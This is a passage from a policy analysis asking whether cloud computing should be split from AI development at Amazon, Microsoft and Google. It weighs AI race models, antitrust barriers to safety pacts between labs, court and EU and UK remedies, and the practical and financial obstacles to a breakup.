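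*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

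A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

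- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ.
- If it wins, a disaster is more likely by ε. It wins with probability 1/n, so this costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en). More teams make it worse because each one is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose shortcuts matter, while the gain from a shortcut stays the same. With µ = 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

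| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

Extra teams also always increase the danger when all teams know each other's capability. When each team knows only its own, the result depends on µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with shortcuts. If µ is low, extra teams still increase the danger. But with µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take shortcuts and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually helps and that dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

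These percentages come from a simplified model and aren't forecasts. In the model, the race has a single finish line, teams choose their safety level once, and no regulator or court punishes recklessness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. A company that expected to bear more of the damage from its own accident would be more careful.

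More recently, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect advanced AI to do them more harm than good, because a disaster caused by a rival would harm them anyway. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

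Some evidence supports the opposite effect. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms can release AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experience.

The institute's plan would separate clouds from AI, so right after the sale the same labs would be building the same models. The number of competitors in the race would rise later if fairer access to computing power brought in new labs, or if the independent clouds started building models themselves. It could also fall if Amazon or Microsoft gave up on its in-house models. But the plan aims to open the market to new AI developers, so the better it works, the stronger this objection becomes.

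Unwinding the cloud companies' investments could also raise enmity, because Amazon, for example, would no longer gain anything if Anthropic or OpenAI won.

### Is the concentrated market any safer?

Defenders of a breakup can reply that today's few large companies are already racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two firms are enough for a race. In its model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, the only stable outcome among the strategies the paper compares is for both to keep pace. Having few competitors therefore doesn't guarantee caution, although a model with two firms can't show that adding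 a third is harmless.

How well firms can see what their rivals are doing may matter more than how many firms there are. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm can safely stop if its rival sees this at once and stops too, and the argument extends to more than two firms. If the rival finds out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals increases the danger, but the teams in their model make one choice and can't respond to each other. AI labs release products repeatedly and can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better on this point.

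Another possible reply is that a cloud company without its own AI would enforce safety rules more evenly. One that competes with its customers could overlook its own model's faults and use a safety rule as an excuse to hold back a rival's model. This is conjecture, because no cloud company has yet given up its AI business. An independent cloud company would also depend more on its largest customers, and might be reluctant to refuse them.

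The institute's other demands make this reply harder to use. It wants cloud providers to serve everyone on equal terms and objects when they cut off customers on their own judgment, but a provider can enforce safety rules only if it can refuse service. A public regulator could resolve this conflict by deciding which customers providers must refuse, but it could impose the same rules on Amazon, Google and Microsoft today, without a breakup.

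### Can competing labs agree to slow down?

If competition pushes labs to move too fast, they could agree to slow down together. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace.

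Antitrust law is an obstacle to safety agreements between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they sell. Such an agreement may be illegal even if the competitors have good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe construction. The Court held that defendants may not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

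Amodei wrote that some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and may not need to under the 1978 ruling.

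Sharing test results or threat warnings is easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing on a release schedule. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of an investigation may deter even clearly useful cooperation. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill.

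Critics see the request as self-serving. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Daniel Hanley, who co-wrote the institute's 2024 report, and Rao call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and propose their own structure for safety talks. The critics' suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down would also protect the leading labs from competition with each other.

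A breakup that brought in more labs would make a voluntary agreement harder to reach, because any lab that stayed out could overtake those that joined. A law that set the same limits for every lab would avoid both this problem and the need for an antitrust exemption, and Congress could pass one without changing who owns the cloud platforms.

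## Could the cloud businesses be split off in practice?

In the United States, a court or Congress could order Amazon, Microsoft and Google to give up their cloud businesses. A court would act under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation. The government would have to prove that a company has monopoly power in a defined market, and that it gained or kept this power by shutting out rivals rather than just by having a better product.

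This law is hard to apply to the cloud market. The three companies dominate the market together, but under Section 2 courts judge each company separately unless they conspired. American courts rarely call a company a monopolist if it has less than half of its market, and even AWS has less than half. Prosecutors could define the market more narrowly, for example as Microsoft's server software. But if the offence lay in the licensing terms for Windows Server, the obvious remedy would be to make those terms fairer rather than to split off the cloud business.

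Winning such a case doesn't guarantee a breakup either. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split into one company for Windows and another for its remaining software. The appeals court overturned the order a year later. It wanted clearer evidence that illegal conduct had caused Microsoft's lasting dominance, and noted that courts had usually reserved breakups for companies that grew through mergers. That reasoning could also count against splitting off the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which the companies mostly built themselves.

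### Why did two judges refuse to break up Google?

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints. He also doubted that Chrome would work as well without Google's systems, and thought that AI chatbots had started to give Google real competition. He instead banned exclusive distribution deals, including those for Gemini, and made Google share some search data with competitors.

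Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had also monopolised two markets in advertising technology: the exchange that auctions space on websites, and the software publishers use to sell it. The department wanted Google to sell the exchange. At closing arguments in November 2025, Brinkema worried that a sale would take too long, while rules of conduct could take effect quickly. In 2026 she too decided against breaking up the company and relied on a monitor to check its behaviour.

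In an interview in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026), Barry Lynn calls the decisions "cowardice". He argues that the judges' own findings pointed towards a breakup, but that the judges faced an enormous corporation alone, amid a public debate that Google had shaped. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's Tech Policy Clinic and used to work in antitrust enforcement, puts more of the blame on the government. Google said it was nearly impossible to separate its systems, and the enforcers lacked the engineering talent to show otherwise. Kshirsagar adds that Google advertises Gemini as a powerful tool for rewriting code, so it should be able to explain why rewriting its own code would take so long. Lynn agrees that the department explained the remedy poorly, and partly blames the handover between administrations.

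Kshirsagar's explanation is more useful to anyone planning a cloud case, because it identifies something enforcers could do better next time. But engineers could have answered only some of the judges' doubts. Mehta's point that Google hadn't used Chrome to break the law is a legal one, and it would also apply in a cloud case unless the government could show that the company had used its cloud business to break the law.

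Lynn still counts the cases as a victory, because he thinks they deterred Google from disruptive takeovers. But in November 2025 the Justice Department cleared Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a cloud security company.

### Could Congress order it directly?

Congress could require separation without proof of a monopoly. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, introduced in 2021, would have barred the largest platforms from owning businesses that sell through the platform or create a conflict of interest. The House Judiciary Committee approved it 21 to 20, but the full House never voted on it. In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) thinks it would probably have covered all three clouds. Both this bill and a 2023 Senate bill, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, would have left the FTC to decide case by case which platforms to cover.

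Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, has drafted a law for the cloud. The law itself would require companies to separate their cloud businesses. An agency would help sort individual products, but companies couldn't avoid separating by waiting for it to finish. The former parent and the new cloud company couldn't share staff or directors.

The draft sets no minimum company size, so it could cover more companies than the Open Markets Institute's plan, which applies to three. SpaceX, for example, might have to choose between its Grok models and renting out computing power. A company could still run data centres for its own use, and Ramzanali accepts that this leaves some vertical integration in place.

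Legislation is the most direct legal route, but the obstacle is political. Members of both parties have sponsored bills to separate digital platforms, and Congress has passed none of them.

### What could Europe and Britain do?

EU antitrust law can apply to a company with a smaller market share than American monopoly law usually requires, but it makes breakups a last resort. The European Commission may order one only if no behavioural remedy would work as well, or if the behavioural remedy would burden the company more. Companies have therefore offered some of the most important divestitures the Commission has secured. In 2008, for example, the German energy group E.ON agreed to sell its high-voltage grid after the Commission suspected it of favouring its own power stations.

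The Commission has been similarly cautious with Google. In 2023 it said that only a sale seemed likely to remove the conflicts of interest in Google's advertising business. When it fined the company €2.95 billion in September 2025, it still asked Google to propose its own solution first.

The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) explains why AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers under the DMA even though they miss its numerical thresholds. They have large, locked-in customer bases and seem to have invested far more than their competitors. Their AI tools and partnerships have also become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement".

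The final decision is late. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to designate both services in November 2026. By 6 December it had announced nothing, though *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that two unnamed sources had told Reuters the designation was coming. Amazon argues that another EU law, the Data Act, already regulates the cloud. According to TechSpot, Microsoft complains that the Commission overlooked Google Cloud and Gemini, a complaint close to the institute's criticism.

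After designation, the companies would have six months to comply, and they could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide sales for a breach, or 20% for a repeated one. The DMA bans gatekeepers from using their business customers' private data to compete with them, so it addresses the copying that worries Lina Khan. It also requires gatekeepers to let customers switch providers and take their data with them.

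The DMA's rules on favouritism suit the cloud less well, because lawmakers wrote them with consumer platforms in mind. The ban on self-preferencing concerns rankings, so it might stop Amazon from listing its own models first in a catalogue, but it doesn't cover who gets scarce chips. The duty to offer fair terms of access applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to clouds. A third investigation is examining whether the law needs to change. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*, it covers technical barriers between clouds, bundling, restricted access to data and one-sided contracts.

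Even after designation, the Commission would have to find that a company had broken the DMA at least three times in eight years, and then complete another investigation, before it could order a sale. A breakup by this route would probably come in the 2030s, if at all.

Britain has the most flexible existing law. In a market investigation, the CMA can order a sale without proving that anyone broke the law, if some feature of the market harms competition and the remedy is proportionate. Its predecessor used this power to make BAA, the owner of Heathrow, sell Gatwick and Stansted airports. But the CMA ended its cloud investigation in 2025 without ordering anything, and recommended considering AWS and Microsoft under Britain's newer digital markets law.

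Location is also a problem for European authorities, because most of the three companies' engineers and data centres are in the United States, whereas BAA's airports were in Britain. They could more realistically demand separate ownership of the companies' European operations, but those operations would still need American software and chips.

### Where would the line between cloud and AI fall?

Ramzanali would keep cloud infrastructure (rented servers, storage and networks) together with platform services, such as databases and developer tools. AI models, AI applications and finished software that depend on the cloud would go to a different owner. An independent AWS therefore could not own AI models, a question the institute leaves open.

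Some products would be much easier to place than others:

| Product | Likely owner after the split | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rented servers, storage and AI chips | Cloud company | The former parent may still need much of the capacity |
| Databases and developer tools | Cloud company | Many now have AI features built in |
| Catalogues of other developers' models | Cloud company, probably | The former parent's models become one supplier among many |
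| Gemini, Nova and Microsoft's in-house models | AI company | They need computing power from somewhere |
| Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace | Software company | They share log-in and other systems with the cloud |

High Scalability's *The Cloud is Not a Railroad* argues that there is no sensible place to divide a cloud. It replies to a 2022 essay in which the writer Cory Doctorow recommended separating clouds as lawmakers once separated railroads. A railroad carries freight without changing it, but a cloud consists of many services built on one another, and moving some of them to other companies would make it harder to build good software. The article's main example is Nitro, the hardware and software AWS designed to make its servers faster and more secure. It argues that AWS would have had little reason to invent Nitro if it could have offered only a basic platform, and that outages would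 last longer if several companies ran parts of one system and blamed each other when it failed.

These objections are strong against separating infrastructure from platform services, but much weaker against Ramzanali's version, which keeps the two together because he thinks separating them isn't feasible today. AWS would keep Nitro and the services that use it. The products that are hard to assign would instead be those with AI features, such as a database that answers questions in plain English. If the database belongs to the cloud company but needs a model to work, the company would have to license one. That seems manageable, but AWS lists 356 products and Azure more than 300, and Amazon and Microsoft would dispute where many of them belong.

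### Could the data centres themselves be divided?

AWS would be the easiest to separate, because Amazon already reports AWS's finances separately and its retail business uses AWS much as other customers do. Microsoft's office software and Azure share systems for identifying users, so Microsoft would need to duplicate these systems or let the two separated companies share them for several years. Google Cloud would be the hardest to separate, because it shares data centres, networks and the software that assigns work to machines with Search, YouTube and Gemini.

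Microsoft and Amazon have shown that they can create separate clouds when a market requires it. In China, an independent company, 21Vianet, has run a separate version of Microsoft's Azure since 2014. In January 2026, Amazon's AWS opened a European cloud in Germany that is physically and logically separate from its other regions and has its own management. These examples weaken any claim that separation is technically impossible. But both clouds were built from scratch, which is easier than dividing a system that customers are already using, and both depend on the American companies' software.

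Custom chips would tie a cloud business to its former parent for longer. If Google's TPU business went with Google Cloud, Gemini's developers would have to buy or rent chips from a separate company. The two companies would probably sign a long supply contract to prevent disruption. If that contract also reserved the best chips for Gemini, it would recreate the favouritism that the breakup was meant to end.

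### Who would pay for new data centres?

An independent cloud company would need a lot of capital. In 2026 Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Those budgets cover more than rented computing power. Amazon's, for example, includes warehouses.

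The three cloud businesses depend on their parent companies to different degrees. In 2025 AWS earned about $46 billion of Amazon's $80 billion operating profit, so it doesn't rely on Amazon's retail profits. Google Cloud earned only about $14 billion of Alphabet's $129 billion, while Alphabet spent over $90 billion on equipment and buildings. Search and advertising paid for most of that spending. Microsoft doesn't publish Azure's profit, but its very profitable software business could cover a large part of Azure's costs.

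Profits from other businesses no longer cover all of the companies' spending, though. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that Alphabet's spending now exceeds the cash it generates. The companies borrow the difference. An independent cloud company could also borrow, but at a higher interest rate.

If an independent AWS spent $160 billion a year and generated $100 billion in cash, it would have to raise the other $60 billion. If lenders charged it one percentage point more than they charge Amazon, the first year's borrowing would cost an extra $600 million a year, and after five years of such borrowing the extra cost would reach $3 billion a year. A company as profitable as AWS could afford this. The bigger danger is a downturn, when lenders might refuse to lend at all. An independent AWS would then have to stop building, while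 Amazon could continue with money from its retail business.

Long contracts such as Anthropic's would help a separate cloud company borrow, because banks will lend against the expected income. But the company's credit would then depend on whether a few AI labs could pay their bills.

Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain from a split. They would receive shares in the new company or the money from selling those shares, some customers would prefer to rent from a company that doesn't compete with them, and investors often value a focused business more highly than a conglomerate. This may be true of AWS, but it is less convincing for Google Cloud, which would lose Alphabet's advertising income during a building boom. Supporters of separation may welcome that loss, since Khan lists ending such subsidies as one of the purposes of separation.

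High Scalability also warns that a separated cloud business would invest too little, because regulated prices wouldn't cover its huge fixed costs. Price caps could reduce investment in this way, but separation doesn't require them.

### What do AT&T and IBM show?

AT&T is the most encouraging precedent for a breakup. It agreed to the split in January 1982 and completed it two years later, even though it had about a million employees. It kept its long-distance service and equipment manufacturing, and seven new regional companies took over the local networks. For every ten AT&T shares, investors received one share in each regional company. AT&T's share of the long-distance market then fell from around 90% to about half by the mid-1990s.

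The cloud businesses differ from AT&T in important ways. AT&T's local telephone companies were regulated monopolies with steady income from millions of households, so they could borrow easily. Engineers could also identify where a local network ended and a long-distance line began. And AT&T agreed to its breakup, after years of litigation and with the trial going badly, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Google would probably fight through every appeal.

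The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969, seeking a breakup, but dropped the case thirteen years later, on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. By then the computer market had changed greatly. But with the lawsuit approaching, IBM had decided to sell software separately from its machines, which helped independent software companies grow. Ramzanali cites research crediting the actions against IBM, AT&T and Microsoft with helping innovation. Only AT&T was broken up, so the research supports bringing such cases more than it supports breakups.

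### What would milder options leave unsolved?

The American Choice and Innovation Online Act, another bill from 2021, would have banned large platforms from favouring their own products, and it listed ten forbidden practices. Enforcing such a non-discrimination rule might be easier for clouds than it was for telephone lines, because clouds record who asked for chips and when they got them. An auditor could compare waiting times for Gemini's developers with those for outside labs. But large customers negotiate private prices and contracts, so equal terms would be hard to define. The cloud's owner would also still profit from getting around the rule.

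Interoperability rules make it easier to leave a cloud. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans charges for switching providers, though providers may still recover their costs when a customer uses two clouds at once. These rules help ordinary businesses more than AI labs. A lab can't move if no other cloud has spare chips, and it may have to rewrite software designed for Amazon's or Google's chips.

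Giving the cloud business separate management under the same owner would go further. Britain tried this with BT, its former telephone monopoly. In 2006 BT put its local network into a unit called Openreach, which had its own managers and a duty to treat BT's competitors equally. Ten years later the regulator, Ofcom, concluded that Openreach still had an incentive to favour BT and that BT had too much influence over its investments. Openreach then became a distinct company with its own board, but BT still owns it. A cloud business run this way could keep borrowing on its parent's credit, but the parent would still have a say in how much it spent on chips.
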